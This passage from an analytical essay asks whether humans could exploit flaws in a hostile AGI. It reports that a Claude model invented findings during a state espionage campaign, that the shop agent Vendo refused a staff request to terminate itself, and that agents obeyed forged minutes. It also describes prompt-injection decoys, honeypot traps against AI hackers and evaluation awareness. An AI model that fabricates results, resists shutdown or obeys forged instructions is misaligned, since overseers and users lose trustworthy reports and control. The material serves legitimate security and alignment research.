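Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards also block some harmless requests. According to paddo, they lowered scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, by 5.1 points, even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

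None of these findings is a success rate for prompt injection, so they cannot show how much that flaw has shrunk since 2025. Any such rate would also need to state the number of attempts. If each session has the same chance p of success and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one success in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of success per session | 10 sessions | 100 sessions | 1,000 sessions |
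|---|---|---|---|
| 27.1% (indirect attacks in 2025) | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5.7% (direct attacks in 2025) | 44% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Therefore, even if a developer cut the 2025 success rate for indirect attacks by a factor of 271, to 0.1%, an attacker with 1,000 sessions would still probably succeed. Real sessions are not independent, so an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the table's figures, and one who keeps repeating an idea the model resists will do worse. The best-defended models probably resist more single attempts than they did in 2025, but this is weak evidence about whether they would resist a thousand attempts.

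### Trained to comply, or unable to tell

A hostile AGI would be less likely to share these weaknesses if they come from training models to be helpful. Anthropic suspects that this training caused many of Claudius's problems, and says that Claudius approached business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Claudius's behavior fits this explanation, since it gave in on discounts after agreeing that they made no sense, and to the forged minutes after recognizing that they were probably fraudulent. Better prompts reduced the problem, and later Claude models lied to suppliers to get lower prices.

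Lack of ability probably played some part too. Sonnet 3.7 was much weaker than Opus 5.5, and Claudius may have forgotten its goals as its context window filled up. The two Claude models also had different instructions, since models in Vending-Bench are told that only their final bank balance counts.

Prompt injection is harder to blame on niceness alone, because an agent that cares nothing for other people could still mistake a stranger's text for an order from its owner or for its own notes. The more capable models in the 2025 contest were not much more robust, which suggests that the problem is not just a lack of general intelligence. Training may contribute, because it rewards models for following instructions in a huge variety of texts, and that habit could easily extend to instructions from the wrong person.

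A hostile AGI would not want to please its customers, so persuading it to give things away would probably not work. It might still tend to follow instructions if it had developed from a language model trained to do so. Defenders already plant text to disrupt AI-run hacking, which can work only if an attacker's agents sometimes follow it. But an AGI that had turned against its developers would already have stopped complying in at least one important way, and it would have good reason to distrust any text its opponents could have written.

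An AGI that ran as many copies, or kept notes for later, would find it harder to do without messages from itself. It would have to trust some of them, and its opponents could try to forge them. Claudius passed the Journal's forged minutes to Cash, and Cash gave in after the two discussed them. An AGI could protect itself by signing its messages cryptographically, as people do, but this would not help if a copy that had already been fooled signed the message.

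An obedient AGI has a more lasting problem, because it must accept orders from someone, and other people can impersonate that person. Refusing more orders would only partly solve this. During the Fortune test, a staff member asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. That was sensible if the staff member had no authority over it, but an agent that also refused its owner would be dangerous. The agent has to distinguish its owner from a stranger, even when the stranger has spent hours preparing a forgery.

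## Defenders who exploit the flaws of AI hackers

Criminals and governments now use language-model agents to break into computers, and security researchers have started to exploit the agents' weaknesses to stop them. This is probably the closest existing test of whether humans could exploit the flaws of a hostile AGI, because the agent is trying to do harm and the defender cannot inspect or switch off its model. But these agents are much less capable than an AGI would be, and people still choose their targets.

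### Why an agent has to read the decoy

A honeypot is a decoy computer system that attracts intruders. It has no real users, so anyone who logs in is probably an attacker. A defender can do the same on a smaller scale by planting a fake password and waiting for someone to use it.

Decoys work on people too. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a study of 47 participants in which deception made them about 22% less likely to identify a real security risk. In another study, of 130 hackers who test defences for a living, those who knew there might be decoys made less progress, even when they could not tell which systems were fake.

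Attacking AI agents give defenders an extra opportunity. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes such an agent as working in a loop, in which it chooses an action, reads the target's response and uses that response to choose the next action. Defenders control how their own systems respond. Claudius could have ignored the Journal's forged minutes, but an agent breaking into a network has to read what the network sends back to know whether its last step worked.

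### Mantis and other early traps

Pasquini and colleagues used prompt injection for defence in Mantis, which runs fake services alongside a machine's real ones. When an agent breaks into a fake service, Mantis adds instructions to the reply that a person would not see. The instructions either send the agent into an endless series of pointless tasks or lead it to expose the attacker's own computer.

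Mantis waits for the break-in partly because an innocent visitor would not exploit a security hole, so doing so is good evidence of hostile intent. The agents were also easier to manipulate once they had made some progress. The fake services imitate ones that are often vulnerable in hacking competitions, because models' training data includes a lot about these competitions and the models tend to try the same targets first.

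The defender did not need to know how the real system was vulnerable. Against agents built on GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models, Mantis both kept the agent from its goal and successfully trapped or counterattacked it more than 95% of the time.

Those models are now two years old, and developers have since trained their successors to resist injected instructions. The success rate would probably be lower today.

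*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes defences that rely less on giving the agent orders. They exploit models' attention biases, their limited memory, and the way they read text in chunks instead of letter by letter. Some defences hide valuable systems behind misleading information, some plant fake credentials that expose an AI intruder, and others keep the intruder stuck in a loop.

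Cordeiro and colleagues tested these defences on 11 machines built for hacking practice. They reported that the defences protected all 11 and that most of the techniques needed no prompt injection, so training a model to ignore strangers' instructions would not be enough to protect it. But neither these agents nor the ones that faced Mantis had been given any information about how to recognise a decoy.

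### What changed when the attacker knew about decoys

Cordeiro and colleagues built two versions of an attacking agent called Rouxii, with the same models, tools and targets. One version received only the raw results of its scans. The other also received an explanation of which details were typical of decoys, and a rule for classifying what it found.

The targets were decoys that imitated a remote-login service or industrial equipment, along with one real login service. The researchers arranged them in 11 ways and ran everything 12 times with three openly available models. Together with tests of two existing hacking tools, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, these runs produced 1,544 reports. Each version of Rouxii had 1,008 chances to identify a decoy. The uninformed version did so 189 times (19%) and the informed version 979 times (97%).

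Both versions saw almost the same evidence. The scans contained at least one known sign of a decoy or a real system in 1,232 of 1,237 cases for the uninformed version and in 1,247 of 1,252 for the informed one. The uninformed models still usually treated the decoy as real. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that "framing, not evidence" limits detection.

The difference may reflect more than framing, because the longer prompt also told the models what the signs meant. The combined results for the three models suggest that missing knowledge was a large part of the problem.

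| What the decoy imitated | Uninformed version identified | Informed version identified |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login | 68% | 98% |
| Web page of an industrial device | 38% | over 99% |
| Industrial controller (Modbus protocol) | 0% | 90% |
| Industrial controller (S7 protocol) | 2% | over 99% |
| Fuel-tank gauge | 2% | 99% |

Models' training data contains far more about login services and web pages than about fuel-tank gauges. When models were already familiar with how a real system behaves, they often noticed on their own that something was wrong. One model became suspicious of a login service because it accepted nonsensical usernames.

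The informed version also raised fewer false alarms, calling the real login service a decoy in one of 142 cases, compared with seven for the uninformed version. But the experiment had no real industrial equipment, so a model that called every industrial device a decoy would have scored just as well on those devices.

An agent that recognised a decoy could also attack it. The researchers had supplied ways to disable some decoys or make them report false information, and the informed agents used these methods in 655 of the 663 cases where they could. A decoy that the attacker recognises can therefore be worse for the defender than no decoy.

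PentestGPT stalled on 511 of the 1,008 decoys without reaching a conclusion, and in another 115 cases it reported findings about a service it had never contacted. One of its runs took about two and a half hours, while the uninformed Rouxii typically needed five minutes. The decoys wasted its time without having to convince it of anything, mostly because its tools did not support the industrial protocols. Better tools would probably fix that.

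### Decoys beside the target and decoys in the way

An agent can ignore a decoy if it finds the real target first. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested a decoy that adapts its responses to what the agent does, next to a real web page with a known security hole. Across eight attacking agents, the decoy reduced successful attacks on the real page only from 95.8% to 79.2%. The decoy in *AgentSnare* (2026) absorbed 49.9% of the attacking agents' actions, compared with 15.6% for a widely used older decoy. None of the four attacking models compromised the real target on any of 15 tasks. The two experiments used different agents and tasks, so they don't show which decoy is better.

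A small experiment from November 2026 shows how a decoy can fail. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) put decoys next to a service that was accidentally leaking a real key. The attacking model found the key, took the protected records in six steps and never touched a decoy.

Ghifiardi then compared three set-ups, with 20 attacks on each. All 20 attacks succeeded when the leak was in place, and none did when it was closed. When a fake key was put where the leak had been, again none succeeded, but the defender detected and locked out the attacker in 19 of the 20 attacks. Closing the leak was therefore enough to stop the attacks, and the decoy only added a way to catch the attacker.

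Bait that attracts hostile agents can also attract harmless ones. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but chose the fake one it had found, so the system locked it out. The models in these experiments were very small, so stronger ones might not make this mistake.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) combines decoys with a way to divert attackers from the real site. Before any attack, an AI reads a website's source code and plans fake pages and passwords for it. This took 7 to 16 minutes and cost little more than $2 per site. When a visitor uses a decoy or tries something clearly hostile, the system sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the site, where a successful attack does no damage.

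They tested this against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a hacking program that criminals and spies had used in real attacks within weeks of its release. ARTEX ran on a DeepSeek model.

| Attacker and tasks | Real site compromised, no defence | Real site compromised, with defence | Attack succeeded on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
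| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of the 40 defended tasks in the second row had no valid result, but ARTEX did not compromise the real site in any of the recorded invalid runs. On the first 40 tasks, the system typically identified ARTEX after six requests and 27 seconds. ARTEX could still find and exploit security holes, but it usually exploited them in the wrong place.

The researchers did not test a system that detected intruders the same way and then blocked them. Blocking might have protected the real site equally well, although a blocked attacker knows to try something else. The test also assumed that the system could always tell which requests came from the attacker, but a real attacker could come back under another identity.

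ARTEX also reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 defended tasks, counting those with a second version of the defence. In 20 of these, it had not broken into anything. Five of the reports correctly called one item a decoy but presented another as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs, so not every strong agent had this weakness. But the two attackers had different instructions and methods of reporting.

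Another defence identifies the attacking model from what it writes. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built fake services that ask an agent for text before granting its request. A service might, for example, require a written explanation of a change before releasing a password. From differences in the models' wording and choice of details, and any name the agent gave for itself, they picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. A defender who knows which model is attacking could choose a trap that works on it, though identifying the model does not itself stop the attack.

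### Invented findings and real break-ins

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. The group had persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security companies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people approving the main steps. The group broke into a handful of its targets.

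Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The spies had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic suggested, but one of them found the account of invented findings believable.

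The organisations under attack had done nothing to cause these errors and could not have relied on them. The planted secrets in Roh and colleagues' test are more useful because a defender can use them to cause a similar mistake deliberately.

By November 2026, invented findings were no longer enough to stop the best models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that it took five months to build.

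| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models worked without human help. Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen on its earlier test networks. In April, the institute reported that the best model at the time had completed a much easier network in only three of ten attempts.

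No defenders were present during the test. A security team might have noticed an intruder at work for 15 hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start and that OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

The result also limits what we can conclude from Ghifiardi's experiment, where closing the one leak stopped every attack. The builders of the institute's network had tried to leave no holes, and the Astra models still found some. Defenders who cannot find every hole have a stronger reason to use decoys, which work even when the defenders don't know where the holes are. However, nobody has published a test of the defences above against either Astra model, and a model that forms hypotheses and checks them may be much harder to fool than ARTEX.

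### How long a known trick keeps working

A familiar decoy can stop working as soon as the attacker learns about it. Rouxii needed only a longer prompt to adapt, whereas the Go program KataGo had to train against each kind of stone ring and could still lose to the next kind.

In a long attack, an agent's chance of being fooled can depend heavily on how well it recognises decoys. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps and has a 1% chance of meeting a decoy at each one. Its chance of being fooled at least once is about 91% if it recognises 19% of decoys, and about 9% if it recognises 97%.

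Even 9% might be worth having, but this calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent, and in the Rouxii experiment they were not. Two of the three informed models identified all 336 of their decoys. The third made all 29 mistakes, 22 of them on the same kind of industrial controller. More decoys of the familiar kinds would probably not have fooled the first two models.

The information that helped Rouxii was about particular decoys, and a general warning seems to help much less. In every test, Roh and colleagues told their attackers to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to check them against the rest of the site, but ARTEX still reported planted secrets as real. The decoys were different for each site, so nobody could have given ARTEX a list of signs to look for in advance.

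Defenders can therefore restore the weakness by making new decoys, as Go researchers did by finding new rings. This takes little effort when an AI can plan the decoys in minutes. But many defenders don't keep up. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey that used known signs of honeypots to find 7,605 of them on the internet. Operators had not updated 27% of these in the previous 31 months.

A capable attacker could also work out for itself how to spot a new decoy, as ARTEX sometimes did. It distrusted one page because the page returned the same secret for every request, including those that should have failed. If an agent routinely ran such checks, defenders would have to build much more convincing decoys, and in the extreme a decoy would have to behave exactly like the real system.

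However, an AI that recognises a trick doesn't always avoid it. In one report, ARTEX judged that a page was probably a decoy but still listed the secret from it as a sensitive leak. Claudius had the same trouble with discounts and with the forged minutes. An attacker with this flaw could fall into a trap it knew about, at least until its developers got it to act on its own conclusions.

Knowing about decoys can also make an attacker too cautious. The version of Rouxii that was told decoys were present dropped 40% of its planned attacks, compared with 23% for the version that was not told. The dropped attacks included some on real systems as well as some on decoys. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) similarly describes agents that use signs of deception to decide whether a system is worth more effort. A defender might exploit this by making real systems look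 like decoys, though this would work only until attackers learned to expect it.

Defenders may be able to exploit a habit for longer if the attacker cannot easily notice it in itself. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues told six models to hide their identity by giving a false name. The names no longer helped the defender identify the models, but their writing style still did. The researchers did not ask the models to change their style, and an attacker that knew about the method could have another model rewrite its text.

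An attacker that runs many copies of itself could learn about a trap from the first copy to meet it. ARTEX already kept a shared memory across its attacks, and in 22 of 176 runs it retrieved records of an earlier attack on the same security hole. Roh and colleagues could not tell whether this helped or misled it, since a copy that has been fooled may pass on false information. A hostile AGI that checked its records carefully might fall for each trick only once, so defenders would do best to save a new trick for an attack where fooling it once would be enough.

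## Flaws in how an agent makes decisions

Decoys mislead an agent about its surroundings. But an agent that knows all the relevant facts could still choose badly if it uses a faulty rule for making decisions. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Stephen Casper (2020) argued that even a superintelligence could have such a flaw. The flaw would be harmless in ordinary situations, but someone who knew about it could contrive a situation in which the agent made an obviously bad choice.

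### The Achilles Heel hypothesis

The name comes from the Greek hero whose only weak spot was the heel by which his mother had held him when she dipped him in the river Styx. Casper calls a flaw in decision-making an Achilles heel if it has four properties:

- Implantable: design or training can put it into a system.
- Stable: it remains in the system over time.
- Impairing: it causes failures in unusual situations.
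- Subtle: it does little or no harm in typical situations.

The hypothesis is that a system can be extremely good at achieving its goals and still have a flaw in how it makes decisions. Casper accepts that the hypothesis would be false if people could rarely or never build an AGI with such a flaw. A short announcement of the paper, *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, mentions eight candidate flaws, and the revised paper discusses nine.

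KataGo's trouble with rings was also subtle and impairing, but KataGo lost because it misjudged the board. An agent with one of Casper's flaws may understand a game perfectly and err only in deciding what to do. Subtlety could also help keep a flaw stable, since training rarely corrects mistakes in situations that never arise during training.

### A game that the agent always loses

Casper's clearest example involves causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action it expects to have the best effects and ignores anything the choice merely reveals about facts it cannot change. This is probably the most popular theory among philosophers who work on rational choice.

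The agent plays a game against a predictor who has studied its source code. In each round there are two closed boxes, A and B. The predictor works out which box the agent will take, puts −$1 in it (a bill for a dollar) and puts $3 in the other. Suppose the predictor is always right, and let p be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that the predictor expected it to take A. The agent then values the boxes as follows:

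value of A = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 4p

value of B = p × 3 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 4p − 1

| Credence that the predictor expected A | Value of A | Value of B | What the agent takes | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 | −$1 | A | −$1 |
| 0.25 | $2 | $0 | A | −$1 |
| 0.5 | $1 | $1 | Either | −$1 |
| 0.75 | $0 | $2 | B | −$1 |
| 1 | −$1 | $3 | B | −$1 |

The two values always add up to $2, so at least one box looks worth $1 or more. If the agent is about to take A, that is excellent evidence that the predictor expected A, but the agent does not count this against A because taking the box cannot change what is already inside. The agent takes the box that looks worthwhile, loses a dollar and is willing to play again, a trap philosophers call a money pump. Anyone who knows the rule can foresee the loss, so the agent is also not efficient in Yudkowsky's sense.

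Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a version in which the agent may refuse to play and the predictor makes mistakes. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. If she is right 75% of the time, the box the buyer chooses contains money only 25% of the time, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average (0.25 × $3 − $1). But the seller always fills at least one box, so the buyer must think that at least one of them has at least a 50% chance of containing money. A buyer who follows causal decision theory therefore expects to gain at least 50 cents from that box (0.5 × $3 − $1) and buys it.

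The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance if she adjusts the prize. If she is right 55% of the time, she can offer $2.10. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents from at least one of the boxes, but loses 5.5 cents on average.

A causal agent will even pay to prevent its own future choice. Suppose that on Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The agent expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

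### What defenders reply

The usual defense of causal decision theory comes from an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. An accurate predictor has put the million in the closed box only if she expected the agent to take just that box. Causal agents take both boxes and usually leave with $1,000, while people who take just the closed box usually leave with $1 million.

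The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both boxes is still rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality, and a rational person can't change that once the boxes are in place. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking both boxes in realistic versions of the problem.

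This reply is less convincing for the money pump. The causal agent in Newcomb's problem gets the most it can from a poor offer and still leaves with $1,000, but in the seller's game it chooses to buy when it could decline and lose nothing.

Defenders can also reply that nobody could predict the agent well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, however, that anyone who has a program's code can predict it perfectly if it never chooses at random. An agent that tossed a coin to choose a box would win half the time and make a profit. But causal decision theory gives it no reason to do this unless the boxes look equally good, and a seller who can see it tossing a coin could remove the money.

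A third reply is to change the theory. For example, the agent could consider several estimates of what the boxes contain and judge each purchase by the worst estimate. It would then refuse both of the seller's boxes but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If a change this small is enough, a developer could remove the flaw without replacing the whole theory.

Under the main rival, evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Such an agent refuses the seller's boxes, since buying one is a sign that it is probably empty. But it is vulnerable to other traps. In one, an honest and infallible predictor writes to the agent that either it will send $100 or it has a hidden condition that will harm it later, but not both. Sending the money cannot cure the condition, but it would be a sign that the agent doesn't have it,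 so the agent pays.

A developer could accidentally train an agent either to take one box in Newcomb's problem or to take both. Casper argues that an agent that learns only from the results of its actual choices would come to take one box, because that choice keeps paying better. If it also compared each result with what the other choice would have earned in the same round, it would learn to take both.

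### Whether a competent agent would avoid sure losses

Many writers on AI have argued that a highly capable agent would not have weaknesses like these. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent, customers and investors will favor the best ones, and AI systems will help improve their successors. An agent that could see its own flaw might also rewrite itself to fix it. Losing money for nothing is incompetent, so these pressures should remove the habit.

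Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a precise version of the argument that an AGI will behave as if it were maximizing expected utility. This means choosing the action with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. Such an agent's preferences must satisfy certain rules, and an agent that breaks some of them can suffer a guaranteed loss. Suppose an agent with an apple prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny each time to trade what it has for something it prefers. After three trades, it has its apple back and is three pennies poorer.

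Bales finds three problems with the argument. The first is that one of the rules, called continuity, is an exception, because nobody has shown that breaking it leads to a sure loss. An agent breaks continuity if, for example, it would pay a penny to avoid a disaster however unlikely the disaster was. This may be wasteful, but the agent avoids a risk in return.

The second problem is that avoiding every possible sure loss may not be worth the effort. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If three directors rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Companies keep this system, presumably because rivals rarely manage to exploit it or because its benefits outweigh the losses.

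An AGI might have little reason to make its preferences fully consistent. A flaw does it no harm unless someone knows about it and can use it, and an opponent could often cheat even a perfectly consistent agent by lying to it. The AGI could put the same effort into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets. Full consistency can also require more computation than any real system has.

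An AGI with circular preferences might not want a successor with consistent ones. If the AGI preferred C to A, and the successor preferred A to C, the successor would pay to trade C for A, which the AGI would consider harmful.

The third problem is that an observer can explain any behavior as maximizing expected utility by assuming the agent has suitable goals. The fruit trader may have wanted a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it wasted nothing. People therefore can't tell whether they have exploited an agent unless they know what it wants.

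Bales still thinks development will push an AGI toward avoiding sure losses, especially in situations it often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk. Those situations could include most of its dealings with humans. He leaves aside the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, so his analysis does not settle what would happen to the money pump in particular. But his weighing of costs and benefits suggests that the flaw would last longest in an agent that rarely met anyone able to predict it. He also notes that an adversary with access to an AGI's source code could change the balance of costs and benefits.

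Casper concedes that many of the flaws would be unstable in an agent that could modify itself or design a successor. A causal agent that expected to face Newcomb's problem would change its own code to take one box, but only before the predictor examined it. Afterwards, the agent would see no benefit in the change, because it could no longer affect whether the money was in the box.

### How language models handle the dilemmas

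*GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas* describes the first test of these traps on a strong language model, an informal series of conversations about the cases in Casper's paper. GPT-4 agreed to pay the blackmailer, and it made a losing choice in Newcomb's problem after a few tries. In a game where waiting always seemed better than stopping, it chose to keep losing forever. It avoided the traps that use mathematical logic only because it wasn't good enough at the logic to follow them.

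Some of these failures appeared only after several attempts, so they do not show what GPT-4 would usually have done. A commenter asked whether GPT-4 had fallen for the traps or had just produced likely-sounding text. The tester agreed that it was probably better to think of GPT-4 as a predictor of text than as an agent.

Newer models do better on the same kind of question. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of models from early 2026, and its title gives the three results. The models took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in an imaginary world where smoking itself is harmless but a genetic defect causes both smoking and cancer. A causal agent would smoke but take both boxes, while a simple evidential agent would take one box but refuse to smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the defect. In both cases, the models gave the answer Casper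 considers best.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it and wake her again on Tuesday. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, the probability of heads is one half, while others, called "thirders", say it is one third. GPT-4 had answered one half. An agent that gives this answer and follows causal decision theory would be attracted to two bets that together always lose $2.

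| Coin | Bet on Sunday | Bet at each waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$13 | +$11, once | −$2 |
| Tails | +$16 | −$9, twice | −$2 |

The Sunday bet looks good to anyone, since it gains $1.50 on average. At each waking, the agent expects the second bet to gain $1 on average (½ × $11 − ½ × $9). If the agent thought the probability of heads was one third, it would expect to lose $2.33 on average and would refuse the bet.

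Researchers have since built a much larger test, DTBench. It has 407 questions, each with a correct answer, about how an agent should reason when someone can predict it or when it meets near-copies of itself. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the questions correctly.

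The best models therefore understand these dilemmas very well, but they might still make mistakes they understand, as Claudius did with its discounts. DTBench also measures average performance, not worst-case performance.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similar its opponent was to itself, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

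Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Their written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly because they expected a similar opponent to make the same choice, not out of kindness. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, often because it treated the other player's decision as something it could not affect, as a causal agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, but it never cooperated at higher similarities.

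An opponent could exploit these choices without being able to predict the model accurately. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise. Models that compared their own reasoning with another model's also tended to judge the two highly similar, so letting them check for themselves would not reliably help. Kundu and colleagues did not test an opponent who lied about the score, but one who convinced any of the six models that they were near-copies, and then defected, would get the best result in the game and leave the model with the worst. GPT-5.4 mini would be safe from this trick, but it would also fail to cooperate with real copies of itself.

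### Whether humans could set the traps

It is not hard to predict people's choices slightly better than chance. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock, paper, scissors against humans and won 61% more often than it lost. An AI's developer could use a much stronger method: giving a copy of the system the same offer and seeing what it does. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the copy's choice would not always match the original's, but it would only have to match more often than chance.

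The money pump is most practical for opponents who already have considerable access to a hostile AGI, but they have less need for the money pump. If they had an up-to-date copy of the AGI, they could probably use it to find a simpler weakness, as researchers did with KataGo.

Exploiting an agent with the Sleeping Beauty problem requires control over its memory. This would be very difficult with a person, but anyone who runs an AI can stop it and restart it without its latest memories. A hostile AGI that controlled its own computers would not be vulnerable to this.

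Other traps depend on planting a belief. Casper suggests convincing an AGI that it may be in a simulation whose operators will punish bad behavior, which would give it a reason to behave well even if humans could not switch it off. Current models already show some suspicion of this kind. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports significant rates of awareness that they might be under evaluation.

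Casper warns that an AGI's belief that it is in a simulation could fade if nobody ever intervened. Suppose an AGI is 90% confident that it is in a simulation where the operators would punish each bad act half the time. After ten unpunished acts, its confidence should fall below 1%. It could test this with small offenses before risking a serious one.

Even a trap that works is useful only if it makes the AGI lose something that matters. Most of these games also depend on the agent following the rules, but a powerful agent that wanted the money could take it. Casper adds that people who can tempt an agent with an imaginary reward could often get the same result by offering a real one. A bribe would work even on an agent with no flaw in its reasoning, as long as it trusted them to pay.

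Like the ring attack, these traps would be less useful against an AGI once someone had published them. In the discussion of *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, one commenter proposed keeping the best puzzles secret as a last defense against a hostile AI, but gave them only about a 0.1% chance of working. Another replied that any AI these puzzles could stop would probably run into them without human help, and that people should worry about the kind of AI they would not slow down.

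## Whether a superintelligence would keep such weaknesses

Under Casper's hypothesis, even a superintelligence could have an exploitable flaw. But Yudkowsky thinks it very plausible that an AI with enough general ability would be efficient, meaning that it would make no error that humans could systematically predict in advance. To exploit a weakness at will, people must predict when it will appear, so such an AI would have no weaknesses for them to exploit.

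Even if the first AGI is not efficient in this sense, its successors might be.

### Efficient beliefs and efficient plans

In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to a group of people if they cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to them if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best one they can think of.

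A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but people should not expect to discover that its estimate is 10% too high. Whatever reasoning led them to this conclusion would also be available to the superintelligence, which could lower its estimate.

Yudkowsky compares this with the stock market. The share prices of large American companies can be badly wrong, but anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% changes over a month from public information is almost certainly mistaken. If an easy method existed, investors would use it until it stopped working.

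Yudkowsky compares plans to chess moves. When a strong program makes a strange move, an ordinary player should assume that the move is good, because the player could not find a better one. Yudkowsky did not think this was true for all humans, because a grandmaster with hours to think might still improve on the program's choice, and some programs misjudged fortresses that people understood. Chess programs were far stronger than any human well before they were efficient relative to all humans, meaning that no human could find better moves, and they may not be efficient in this sense even now.

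Both kinds of efficiency require an agent to consider every useful theory or strategy that humans can. Otherwise, the agent would sometimes miss the truth or the best plan.

### A short proof

A commenter on Yudkowsky's article argued that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. The argument has two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
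2. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

If humans could predict one of a superintelligence's errors, the superintelligence could predict it too, since it is better at predicting errors than they are. It would already have corrected the error, so the humans' prediction would be wrong.

If a superintelligence's estimates of the number of atoms in stars were on average 10% too high, for example, it could divide each one by 1.1. Some estimates would still be too high and others too low, but people could no longer predict which.

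### Knowing about a flaw without repairing it

The first premise is plausible for numerical estimates, where the correction is simple arithmetic. Many flaws are harder to correct. A system may be able to estimate that it misreads one image in a thousand but not identify which one. A Go program that had identified its tendency to misjudge rings of stones would still have to find the right move, although it could try to avoid rings.

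People often recognize a mistake and go on making it, as the shopkeeping agent Claudius did with its discounts. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equally long lines have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line looks longer even to someone who has measured both.

Yudkowsky does not consider companies efficient. He points out that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors have regarded as a mistake for years. The investors could not make money by correcting the mistake themselves, so it lasted. A superintelligence made of many parts might have a similar problem if the part that noticed a flaw could not change the part responsible for it.

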